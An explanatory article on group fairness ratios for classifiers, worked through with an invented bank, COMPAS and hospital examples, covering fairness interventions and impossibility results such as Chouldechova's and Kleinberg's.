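# Group fairness ratios as descriptions of model performance: what they show before and after a fairness intervention

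## What are the five group ratios, and how are they calculated?

A group fairness ratio compares a predictive model's results for two groups of people, such as women and men. It divides a measure for one group, for instance the share of correct predictions, by the same measure for the other. A ratio of 1 means the two values are equal. Five such ratios often appear together in the literature on machine learning fairness, and all five are calculated from the same few counts.

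The models are classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into two classes. A bank may use one to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a court may use one to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Because these predictions affect who gets credit and who goes free, researchers and regulators want to know how the predictions differ between groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that anti-discrimination law covers.

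According to *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024), the current wave of research was set off partly by a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica, an American news organisation, found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined the same Florida data and found support for both claims, which were based on different measures of the same predictions.

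### The table of outcomes

The examples from here on use an invented bank with two groups of applicants, A and B, of 1,000 people each. Every applicant has a label, which is the recorded outcome that the bank trains its model to predict and uses to score the model. The label is positive (1) if the applicant repays and negative (0) if the applicant defaults. The bank approves everyone the model predicts will repay, so a positive prediction benefits the applicant. The example also assumes that the bank knows whether every applicant would repay, including those it would refuse, although real lenders seldom know this.

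Most classifiers first produce a score, often between 0 and 1, and the prediction counts as positive if the score is above a threshold that someone has to choose. *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2021), a paper on a software package for checking models, uses 0.5, while *Fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) uses 0.41 for a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica set the threshold at 4 on a ten-point scale, and some critics thought 7 was more suitable. A higher threshold produces fewer positive predictions, both correct and incorrect.

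Once there is a threshold, each applicant falls into one of four cells. In group A, half of the applicants repay, and the cells look like this:

| Group A | Model predicts repayment | Model predicts default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant repays | 400 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
| Applicant defaults | 100 false positives (FP) | 400 true negatives (TN) | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

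"True" and "false" refer to whether the prediction was right, and "positive" and "negative" refer to what the model predicted. A false positive is therefore a loan to someone who defaults, and a false negative is a loan refused to someone who would have repaid. Statisticians call the table a confusion matrix. The base rate is the share of the group whose label is positive, or (TP + FN) / N, where N is the size of the group. For group A it is 500 / 1,000, or 50%. The base rate describes the applicants, so it would be the same whatever model the bank used.

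### Five measures

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are correct, which here means the share of approved applicants who repay. The true positive rate is the share of repaying applicants whom the bank approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulting applicants whom it approves. The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the bank approves.

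| Measure | Formula | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 800 / 1,000 = 0.80 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 400 / 500 = 0.80 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 400 / 500 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 100 / 500 = 0.20 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 |

Accuracy, precision and the true positive rate are all 0.80 in group A, but only because half of its applicants repay and the model makes as many false positives as false negatives. The three formulas have different denominators and give different values in most groups.

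Some authors report the complement of a measure, such as the false negative rate, FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus the true positive rate. If two groups have equal true positive rates, they also have equal false negative rates, but if the groups differ, the two measures give different ratios. In Smith and colleagues' hospital example, the false negative rate is 0.38 for women and 0.62 for men, a ratio of 0.61. The true positive rates are 0.62 and 0.38, a ratio of about 1.63.

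### From measures to ratios

Group B is the same as group A except that only 30% of its applicants repay. The model again approves 80% of those who repay and 20% of those who default, which gives these counts.

| Group B | Model predicts repayment | Model predicts default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant repays | 240 true positives | 60 false negatives | 300 |
| Applicant defaults | 140 false positives | 560 true negatives | 700 |
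| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

A group ratio is one group's value on a measure divided by the reference group's value. With A as the reference group, the precision ratio is (240 / 380) / (400 / 500) = 0.63 / 0.80 = 0.79. The other four ratios are calculated the same way. The groups are at parity on a measure when the ratio equals 1 or is within a stated tolerance of 1. Parity on each of the five measures has its own name.

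| Measure | Group A | Group B | Ratio B/A | Name for parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Overall accuracy equality |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.79 | Predictive parity |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Predictive equality |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.76 | Demographic (or statistical) parity |

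The bank's model is equally accurate for the two groups. It approves repaying applicants at the same rate in both groups, and likewise defaulting applicants. Yet it approves 380 people in group B against 500 in group A, and an approved applicant from group B is less likely to repay. The ratios for these two measures differ from 1 because the groups have different base rates, not because of the model's error rates, and a constraint ties the measures together. Even with equal error rates, the bank makes 140 bad loans in group B and 100 in group A, because group B has more defaulters.

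Sources differ on which group to use as the reference, whose value is the denominator. Wiśniewski and Biecek divide the value for the group they regard as disadvantaged by the value for the privileged group. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used Python library, divides the lowest selection rate by the highest, so its ratio can never exceed 1. With more than two groups, this second method leaves out every group between the lowest and the highest. In an invented hiring example from *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online course book, a model selects 22.6% of men, 14.9% of women and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. The method gives 0.48, the rate for non-binary applicants divided by the rate for men, and does not show the ratio of women's rate to men's, 0.66.

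### What the names mean

The five names come from several papers, most of them on credit or criminal justice. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) defines overall accuracy equality as the same proportion of correct predictions in each group. Chouldechova defines predictive parity at a given threshold, where it holds if people who score above the threshold are equally likely to reoffend regardless of group. Predictive equality is easy to confuse with predictive parity, but it concerns false positive rates. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses the term to mean that, among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, courts detain an equal share of each racial group.

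*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity. In its loan example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The paper also defines equalized odds, a stricter condition that requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. Equalized odds therefore combines equal opportunity and predictive equality, and the bank's model satisfies it exactly. Demographic parity is the oldest of these ideas in the machine learning literature and the simplest, since it ignores the labels and requires only equal selection rates.

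Textbooks often sort the criteria into three families, as do Wiśniewski and Biecek, and also Smith and colleagues. Independence means that predictions are unrelated to group membership, which for yes-or-no predictions is demographic parity. Separation means that predictions are unrelated to group among people with the same label, which for yes-or-no predictions is equalized odds. Sufficiency means that the label is unrelated to group among people with the same prediction. Equal precision meets only half of this condition because it leaves out negative predictions. In the loan example, a predicted default is correct for 400 of 500 refused applicants in group A (80%) and 560 of 620 in group B (about 90%), and none of the five ratios measures that difference directly. Accuracy does not belong to any of the three families.

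All these definitions depend on which outcome counts as positive. Berk and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. In their invented example, the positive outcome is failure on parole, so a positive prediction is likely to be a burden. The example has 1,000 women, half of whom fail, and 1,500 men, two thirds of whom fail. The true positive rate is 0.60 and the false positive rate 0.40 for both sexes. A prediction of failure is correct for 60% of the women who receive one and 75% of the men, which gives a precision ratio, women to men, of 0.80. If success is the positive outcome instead, the same predictions have a precision of 60% for women and 43% for men, and the ratio becomes 1.40. Of the five ratios, only the accuracy ratio is guaranteed to stay the same when the positive outcome is switched.

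Switching which outcome is coded as 1 can also change which measure a name refers to. Hardt and colleagues assumed that 1 marks the outcome that is to a person's advantage, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. If the bank coded default as 1, refusing someone who would have repaid would be a false positive, and their requirement would become equal false positive rates. A table of ratios is hard to interpret unless it states what 1 stands for.

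### Fairness interventions

A fairness intervention is a change intended to make a model fairer. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes three kinds by when they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training. One method, reweighting, gives each case a weight equal to the share of the data that its combination of group and label would make up if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it does make up. Repaying applicants from group B are 15% of the bank's data but would be 20% if repayment were unrelated to group, so each gets a weight of 1.33. Repaying applicants from group A each get 0.80. In-processing changes the training. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of adding an adversary, a second model trained to infer the protected attribute from the first model's predictions, while the first model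 is trained to make this difficult. Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs but not the model itself, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group.

Each kind has drawbacks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that pre-processing works with any learning algorithm but often offers no firm guarantee about how much accuracy will be lost. In-processing typically achieves the best balance between accuracy and the chosen fairness criterion, but a method built for one type of model may not work for another. Post-processing does not require retraining the model, but the version that Hardt and colleagues propose can only be used if each person's group is known when the decision is made. Wiśniewski and Biecek also acknowledge the objection that any method that uses group thresholds may give two similar people different outcomes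 because they belong to different groups.

### A test or a description

One way to use the ratios, before or after an intervention, is as a test. The developer sets an acceptable range around 1, checks whether each of the five ratios falls within it, and counts the passes. Wiśniewski and Biecek's software can calculate twelve measures from the table of outcomes but checks these five, with a default range of 0.8 to 1.25. In their demonstration on the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan records, a logistic regression passes four of the five checks, failing on the false positive rate, while a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) passes all five. The invented bank's model would pass three of the five.

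The ratios can also be used to describe a model's performance by group. Berk and colleagues note that the counts in a table of outcomes, and the proportions calculated from them, can describe the data on hand before anyone draws a conclusion about fairness or a wider population. For example, in the hospital model of Smith and colleagues, a positive prediction means death within 28 days of admission. The model's accuracy is nearly the same for women (0.87) and men (0.88), but it predicts death for 17% of women and 8% of men. It correctly predicts 62% of the deaths among women and only 38% of those among men. It also wrongly predicts death for 8% of the women who survive, compared with 3% of the men. For the women in this sample, the model behaves as if it had a lower threshold. Whether that is unfair depends on facts outside the table, starting with what the hospital does for patients who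 are predicted to die.

Descriptive figures like these have a place in the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which must include information on performance for the specific groups on which the systems are meant to be used. Barr and colleagues point out, however, that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness.

A single study can use the ratios in both ways. *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker, 2023) proposes a pre-processing method and reports the five ratios, women to men, with and without it. It reports them "from a descriptive or explorative point of view" and suggests calling them "fairness-related performance metrics". But its tables also list the number of checks passed, using a band of 0.95 to about 1.05, which is much narrower than the software's default.

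## What does each ratio reveal about how a model predicts?

The five ratios show different things because the measures behind them count different people. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani on models for public policy, illustrates this with a court that sometimes jails the innocent. The false positive rate is the chance that an innocent person goes to jail, while 1 minus precision is the share of people in jail who are innocent. A court can treat two groups alike by one measure and very differently by the other.

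*Measuring Group Fairness*, a tutorial for the Fairlearn library, gives a real example using COMPAS scores for 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants in Florida. A score of 5 or more counts as a positive prediction, and the label is positive if the records show a new arrest within two years. The accuracy figures below follow from the tutorial's error rates and base rates.

| Measure | Who is in the denominator | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio, black to white |
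|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Everyone in the group | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| True positive rate | People with a new arrest | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.42 |
| False positive rate | People without a new arrest | 0.42 | 0.22 | 1.92 |
| Precision | People who scored 5 or more | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| Accuracy | Everyone in the group | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

### One ratio at a time

The selection rate ratio shows how much more often one group gets a positive prediction than another. It needs no labels, so a developer can calculate it as soon as a model is in use, before anyone knows the outcomes. In the COMPAS data the ratio is 1.74, while the ratio of the base rates (52% and 39%) is 1.34, so at this threshold the groups differ more in their predictions than in their recorded arrests. The selection rate does not show whether the model picked the right people. Two groups can have equal rates even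 if the model selects accurately in one and at random in the other. Equal rates are also not always desirable. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that clinicians do not need a model to predict an illness equally often in men and women, because the illness may be more common in one sex.

The true positive rate ratio compares the share of positive cases that the model finds in each group. It leaves out everyone with a negative label, so a model that predicts positive for everybody has a perfect rate in both groups and a ratio of 1. According to *Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences*, a 2025 preprint, true positive rates at a given threshold also vary with the spread of risk in each group, even if the model captures risk equally well in both. If most positive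 cases in one group had a risk near 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 would catch most of them, but it would miss many more in a group whose positive cases often had a risk of 0.4.

The false positive rate ratio compares how often people with negative labels in each group get a positive prediction. At 1.92 it is the largest ratio in the table, and it was the basis of ProPublica's complaint. Its weakness is that the rate changes when easy negative cases enter or leave the data. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, imagines a county where police are far more likely to arrest black residents for minor offences. These arrests add many low-risk defendants to the data, most of whom get low scores. Suppose that 100 of 500 black defendants with negative labels originally had high scores, a rate of 20%. If discriminatory arrests add another 500 low-risk defendants to this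 group and all of them get low scores, the rate falls to 10% and the ratio looks better, although the same 100 people still have high scores.

The precision ratio compares how often positive predictions are correct in each group, and it leaves out everyone the model did not select. Rodolfa and colleagues give a deliberately exaggerated example. A court jails 100 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 3,000 in group B, and 10% of the prisoners in each group are innocent. The selection rate ratio and the precision ratio are both 1. But everyone still free is guilty in group A and innocent in group B. All ten innocent people in group A are in jail, so its false positive rate is 100%, compared with 1.1% in group B.

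The accuracy ratio compares how often the model is right for each group. Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally, so the ratio can hide large differences in the kind of mistake a model makes. COMPAS is about equally accurate for black and white defendants, but among those with no new arrest, 42% of black defendants get high scores, compared with 22% of white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 50% of white defendants get low scores, compared with 28% of black defendants.

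A revised version of the invented bank's model shows how far this can go. This time half of the applicants in each group repay.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Ratio B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The bank makes 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants in each group. In group A, 150 of them are loans to people who default and 50 are refusals of people who would have repaid. In group B, these numbers are reversed. In a more extreme example from Grazioso and colleagues, a model is 85% accurate for both groups, but all its errors are false positives in one group and false negatives in the other.

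### When the labels are wrong

The four ratios other than the selection rate ratio compare predictions with labels, so any error in the labels can distort them. Rodolfa and colleagues give the example of a study of new crimes that uses new arrests as its label. If police watch one group more closely than another, the labels will record more of that group's crimes.

Suppose a court's model performs identically on two groups of 1,000 defendants. In each group, 500 people reoffend, and the model flags 400 of them along with 100 people who do not. Police catch every reoffender in group A but only 80% of those in group B, flagged or not. Group B's records then show 320 true positives instead of 400, and 180 false positives instead of 100. Its false positive rate appears to be 0.30, compared with 0.20 in group A, and its precision appears to be 0.64, compared with 0.80. The accuracy ratio falls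 from 1 to 0.93. The true positive rate ratio stays at 1 only because police miss flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can predict biased labels accurately and still be systematically wrong about the people it is meant for. Someone who does not know how the bias arose cannot detect this from the data alone. Missing labels cause a similar problem. Rodolfa and colleagues observe that in bail decisions, outcomes exist only for the defendants whom courts released.

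### Reading the ratios together

The true and false positive rate ratios are most informative as a pair. If both are above 1, the group gets positive predictions more often, both among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels. This is the case for Black defendants in the COMPAS data and women in the hospital model. If both are below 1, the group gets positive predictions less often, as group B does under the bank's revised model.

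When one group has higher true and false positive rates, the model may be applying a lower threshold to that group, but the same pattern can appear when both groups have the same threshold and different base rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a simulation of two groups whose positive and negative cases are equally easy to tell apart, with a higher base rate in group A. At a shared threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, a ratio of 2.86. The true positive rates are 71.8% and 47.4%, a ratio of 1.51. The scores are probabilities that take the base rate into account, so the same evidence produces a higher score for a member of group A.

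Camp proved that unequal base rates must produce this pattern under two conditions. First, a given score must mean the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups, with higher scores meaning higher chances. Second, the group with the higher base rate must make up a growing share of people as scores rise. At any shared threshold that selects some people but not all, this group then has a higher selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, and its precision is at least as high as the other group's. The COMPAS scores roughly meet both conditions. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about true and false positive rates, even for predictions that ignore group membership.

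Precision can help to separate the two explanations. If two groups have the same base rate, the one with the lower threshold will receive more of the doubtful positive predictions, and its precision will usually be lower. This happens in the bank's revised model, where group A gets loans more readily and has a precision of 0.75, against 0.88 for group B. In the COMPAS data, black defendants get high scores more often and precision is slightly higher for them, which fits a single threshold and unequal base rates. This is only a rough guide, since thresholds and base rates can both differ. Camp also warns against using his results to set an expected range for the ratios.

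When a group's true positive rate ratio is below 1 and its false positive rate ratio is above 1, the model is worse at separating that group's positive cases from its negative ones. A difference in thresholds cannot fully explain this, because lowering a threshold raises both rates and raising it lowers both. Suppose the bank approves 80% of repaying applicants and 20% of defaulting ones in group A, but 70% and 30% in group B. The ratios are 0.88 and 1.50. If half of each group repays, the bank approves 50% of both groups, so the selection rate ratio is 1 even though the model is less accurate for group B.

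*Measuring Group Fairness* describes how this could happen in hiring. Strong candidates for a data science job may have studied either computer science or a quantitative social science, but past managers mostly hired computer scientists. A model trained on their decisions may score everyone without a computer science degree lower. If more of the women than the men studied a social science, the model will make more errors about women.

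If both ratios are 1 but precision and selection rates differ, the groups must have different base rates, as they did with the bank's original model. Pfohl and colleagues explain that we should expect this pattern when the groups differ only in how common positive cases are, so that a repaying applicant from group B looks just like one from group A, and when the model does not use group membership. A model that does use group membership will generally have unequal true and false positive rates, even if it makes the best possible prediction for every applicant.

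Changing the thresholds can change the pattern in the ratios. In the *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulation, lowering group B's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and its true positive rate to 73.4%, close to group A's 26.7% and 71.8%. Group B's precision drops from 68.5% to 53.9%. The ratios now match the pattern that a difference in base rates alone would produce, although the model's scores have not changed. A reader who knows only the ratios therefore cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of its thresholds.

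### Benefit or burden

Which group is worse off depends on what a positive prediction leads to, so none of these patterns shows it alone. At the bank, a high false positive rate means that many people who will default get loans. In a bail decision, it may mean that many people who would not have reoffended wait for trial in jail. The same ratio of 2 can therefore reflect leniency toward a group in lending but harm to it in bail decisions.

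Rodolfa and colleagues suggest focusing on false positives when an intervention is punitive, such as denying bail, and on false negatives when it is assistive, such as a food subsidy. They acknowledge that in many programmes both kinds of error can do harm. For instance, flagging a student who may fail could bring extra teaching or lower expectations.

They also recommend the true positive rate over the false negative rate for programmes that can reach only a small share of the people in need. If a subsidy reaches 4% of needy families in one group and 2% in another, the true positive rate ratio is 2. The false negative rates are 96% and 98%, and their ratio of 0.98 looks like parity.

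### How often do the measures disagree?

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tests whether different fairness measures lead to the same conclusion about a face recognition model. The model, FaceNet, turns each photograph into a list of numbers. If the lists for two photographs are similar enough, the prediction is positive, meaning that both show the same person. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public dataset that has names but no demographic information, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z). These groups stand in for demographic ones, so the results cannot show whether the model is fair to any real demographic group.

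Alsayed compared accuracy, the false positive rate and the false negative rate across the four groups and combined the results in a "Fairness Disagreement Index". The index rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. For each pair of measures, it then averages how far apart the values are and how differently the measures rank the groups. A value of 0 means full agreement, and the index has no fixed maximum. It fell from 1.14 to 1.10 as the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28. With a second model, ArcFace, it ranged from 1.05 to 0.99. Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement and concludes that a single measure is not enough to judge fairness.

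The index values are weak evidence for that conclusion. In the paper's table of results by group, all three measures put the groups in the same order from best to worst. The A–F group has the highest accuracy (0.90) and the lowest false positive and false negative rates (0.05 and 0.03), and the S–Z group is worst on all three. Accuracy has to be reversed before its ranks can be compared with the others, because a high value is good for accuracy but bad for an error rate. Alsayed does not mention doing this. The formula gives about 0.91 for the table's figures without the reversal and 0.02 with it. The A–F figures are also inconsistent with each other, since a group with those error rates must have an accuracy between 0.95 and 0.97.

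Alsayed also reports a result that does not depend on the index. At high thresholds, the largest gap between groups in false positive rates approaches 0, while the largest gap in false negative rates approaches 1. Someone who checked only false positives would conclude that the model treated the groups alike.

*Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) compared 30 fairness measures on seven datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, and repeated each experiment 25 times. The measures often differed markedly on whether a model was biased. Many were also redundant, because the 26 that apply to a model's predictions fell into seven clusters of measures that behaved alike. Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which type of fairness matters and then testing one measure from each relevant cluster.

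However, the clusters may not carry over from one project to another. *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) estimated the correlations between fairness measures by sampling 1,000 models at a time on several datasets. The correlations depended on both the data and the type of model, and were generally weaker for neural networks. Two ratios that rise and fall together in one lender's data may therefore move separately in another's.

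## If an intervention changes one ratio, what must happen to the others?

All five ratios depend on each group's base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. Most interventions can change only the last two. When one ratio changes, some of the others must therefore change too, and arithmetic shows which ones and often by how much.

### Three numbers for each group

In group B of the invented bank, 30% of applicants would repay a loan, and the original model approves 80% of them and 20% of the rest. Approved applicants who would repay make up 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of the group, and approved applicants who would default make up 0.70 × 0.20 = 14%. The selection rate is the sum, 38%. Precision is the share of approved applicants who would repay, 24 / 38, or 63%. The model also correctly refuses applicants who would default, 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of the group, so its accuracy is 24% + 56% = 80%.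 The same steps work for any group.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate |
| Precision | base rate × true positive rate / selection rate |
| Accuracy | base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate) |

There are two ways to calculate the share of a group that gets a loan and repays it. One is precision times the selection rate, and the other is the true positive rate times the base rate. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use this equality to work out which kinds of parity can coexist. Dividing one group's version by the other's gives an identity for the ratios:

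base rate ratio = precision ratio × selection rate ratio / true positive rate ratio

For the bank's original model, this is 0.79 × 0.76 / 1.00 = 0.60, which is also 30% divided by 50%. For the COMPAS scores, it is 1.09 × 1.74 / 1.42 = 1.34, the ratio of the two groups' rates of new arrests.

As long as the base rates stay the same, the right-hand side has to stay the same too. An intervention that raises the selection rate ratio must also raise the true positive rate ratio, lower the precision ratio, or do some of each. If any two of the three ratios are at parity, the base rates decide the third. At the bank, where the base rate ratio is 0.60, the possibilities are these:

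| Ratios at parity | Ratio that follows, B/A |
|---|---|
| Precision and true positive rate | Selection rate: 0.60 |
| True positive rate and selection rate | Precision: 0.60 |
| Precision and selection rate | True positive rate: 1.67 |

The last combination is possible, but the bank would have to find a share of repaying applicants in group B that is 1.67 times the share it finds in group A. Since it cannot find more than 100% of them in group B, it could find at most 60% in group A and would miss the rest. Garg and colleagues conclude that a model of this kind is of limited use when base rates are far apart, because one group's true positive rate has to be very low.

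The identity does not include the false positive rate, and calculating the ratio of false positive rates requires each group's underlying values, not just the other ratios. A group's false positive rate equals its selection rate times the share of its approvals that are wrong, divided by the share of the group that defaults. In group B, this is 0.38 × 0.37 / 0.70, or 0.20.

### Selecting half of group B

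Suppose the bank now approves the same share of both groups. It keeps the model and group A's threshold, but lowers group B's threshold until 500 of group B's 1,000 applicants get loans. Of those 500 loans, 270 go to applicants who repay, which is 90% of group B's repaying applicants. The other 230 go to applicants who default, so group B's false positive rate is 230 / 700, or about 0.329.

| Measure | Group A | Group B before | Group B after | Ratio B/A before | Ratio B/A after |
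|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The selection rate ratio is now 1, and the other four have changed. The identity still gives 0.68 × 1.00 / 1.13 = 0.60, because the same people repay as before. With a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25, the model passes three of the five checks both before and after the intervention, because it gained parity on the selection rate but lost it on the false positive rate.

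The 120 extra loans explain most of this. Only 30 of them (25%) go to people who repay, compared with 63% of the loans that group B already had. The bank now refuses 30 fewer people who would have repaid, but it makes 90 more bad loans, so its mistakes in group B rise from 200 to 260. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), which examines whether interventions help one group at another's expense, would count the bad loans as a sign that the intervention favours group B. Whether those loans help group B depends on how much a default harms the borrower.

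A better model would reduce these side effects but could not remove them. Only 300 people in group B repay, so even a model that ranked every applicant perfectly would give 200 of the group's 500 loans to people who default. Group B's precision could therefore be at most 0.60, and its false positive rate at least 0.286. With group A unchanged, the precision ratio would be at most 0.75 and the false positive rate ratio at least 1.43.

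The bank could also reach selection rate parity by raising group A's threshold until it approves only 38% of that group. If it then approves 68% of group A's repaying applicants and 8% of its defaulting ones, the ratios become 1.18 for the true positive rate, 2.50 for the false positive rate, 0.71 for precision and 1.00 for accuracy. The identity gives 0.60 under both policies. The selection rate ratio is also the same under both, at 1, so it does not show that the first policy makes 120 more loans than the original model and the second makes 120 fewer.

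### Why the ratios rarely all equal 1

The formula for the selection rate shows why the bank could not keep its equal error rates. If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, their selection rates differ by

difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the bank's original model, this is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, the gap between 50% and 38%. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves repaying and defaulting applicants at the same rate, in which case its predictions are no better than chance.

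Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the trade-off between equal selection rates and equal error rates with an invented mortgage lender that uses a model to choose which applications to investigate. The positive outcome is on-time repayment, which 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers achieve. If the lender picks 30% of each group at random, both selection rates and error rates are equal, but the model is useless. If it finds 70% of good payers and wrongly picks 30% of bad payers in both groups, it selects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones. It can select 30% of each group and still find 70% of the good payers in each, but then it wrongly picks 10% of the bad payers among experienced workers and 26% among young ones.

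Bargh and colleagues, at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, point out that auditors often compare only selection rates because they have no reliable labels. Groups can have equal selection rates but unequal error rates, or the reverse. They recommend that auditors check for a difference in base rates, or at least try to estimate it, before interpreting selection rates.

A partial compromise between equal selection rates and equal error rates is possible, but the gaps cannot both be made arbitrarily small when base rates differ. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove a lower limit on the sum of the gap in selection rates and the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The sum must be at least the difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate), using either group's rates. With group A's figures, the bank's minimum is 0.20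 × 0.60 = 0.12. The original model had a gap of 0.12 in selection rates and none in true or false positive rates. After the intervention, the selection rates are equal, but the false positive rates are 0.129 apart.

The best-known impossibility result concerns precision. Chouldechova derives it from a formula that holds for any group and any threshold:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

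The formula follows from the table of outcomes. In any group, the ratio of false positives to true positives equals (1 − precision) / precision. Writing both counts in terms of the base rate and the error rates, and rearranging, gives the formula.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can differ only because of the first factor, the odds of a positive label. These odds are 1 in group A (50 to 50) and about 0.43 in group B (30 to 70). If the bank achieves a precision of 0.80 and a true positive rate of 0.80 in both groups, the false positive rate must be 0.20 in group A and 0.086 in group B. When base rates differ, precision, true positive rates and false positive rates therefore cannot all be equal across the groups, apart from some special cases.

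In Chouldechova's version of the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffend. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. Precision is roughly equal at any cutoff of 4 or more, so ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates and Northpointe's defence both follow from the same arithmetic. Raising the cutoff to 7, as some critics suggested, still leaves a large gap between the error rates.

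There are two familiar exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups and the conflict disappears. If the model predicts perfectly, precision is 1 and both false positive rates are 0 whatever the base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that the second exception requires only that the model make no false positives. A very cautious bank might approve 20% of the repaying applicants in each group and none of the defaulting ones. Precision would be 1 and the true positive rate 0.20 in both groups, although the bank would turn down most of the people who repay. Another exception is a model with no true positives, which would have no practical use.

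Garg and colleagues show that perfect prediction is no longer an exception if selection rates must also be equal. A perfect model selects exactly the people with positive labels, so its selection rates equal the base rates.

### The same conflict for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1, before anyone chooses a threshold. The first of its three conditions is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have positive labels. The second is that people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people with negative labels. A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or perfect prediction is possible.

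The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members with positive labels and x the average score of the others. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p. That average is also p × y + (1 − p) × x, so

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

If y is 1, then x must be 0, and the score is perfect. Otherwise x / (1 − y) equals p / (1 − p). The second and third conditions make x and y the same for both groups, so both groups must have the same odds of a positive label and therefore the same base rate.

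When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets them in this case, but a bank cannot use it to distinguish between applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

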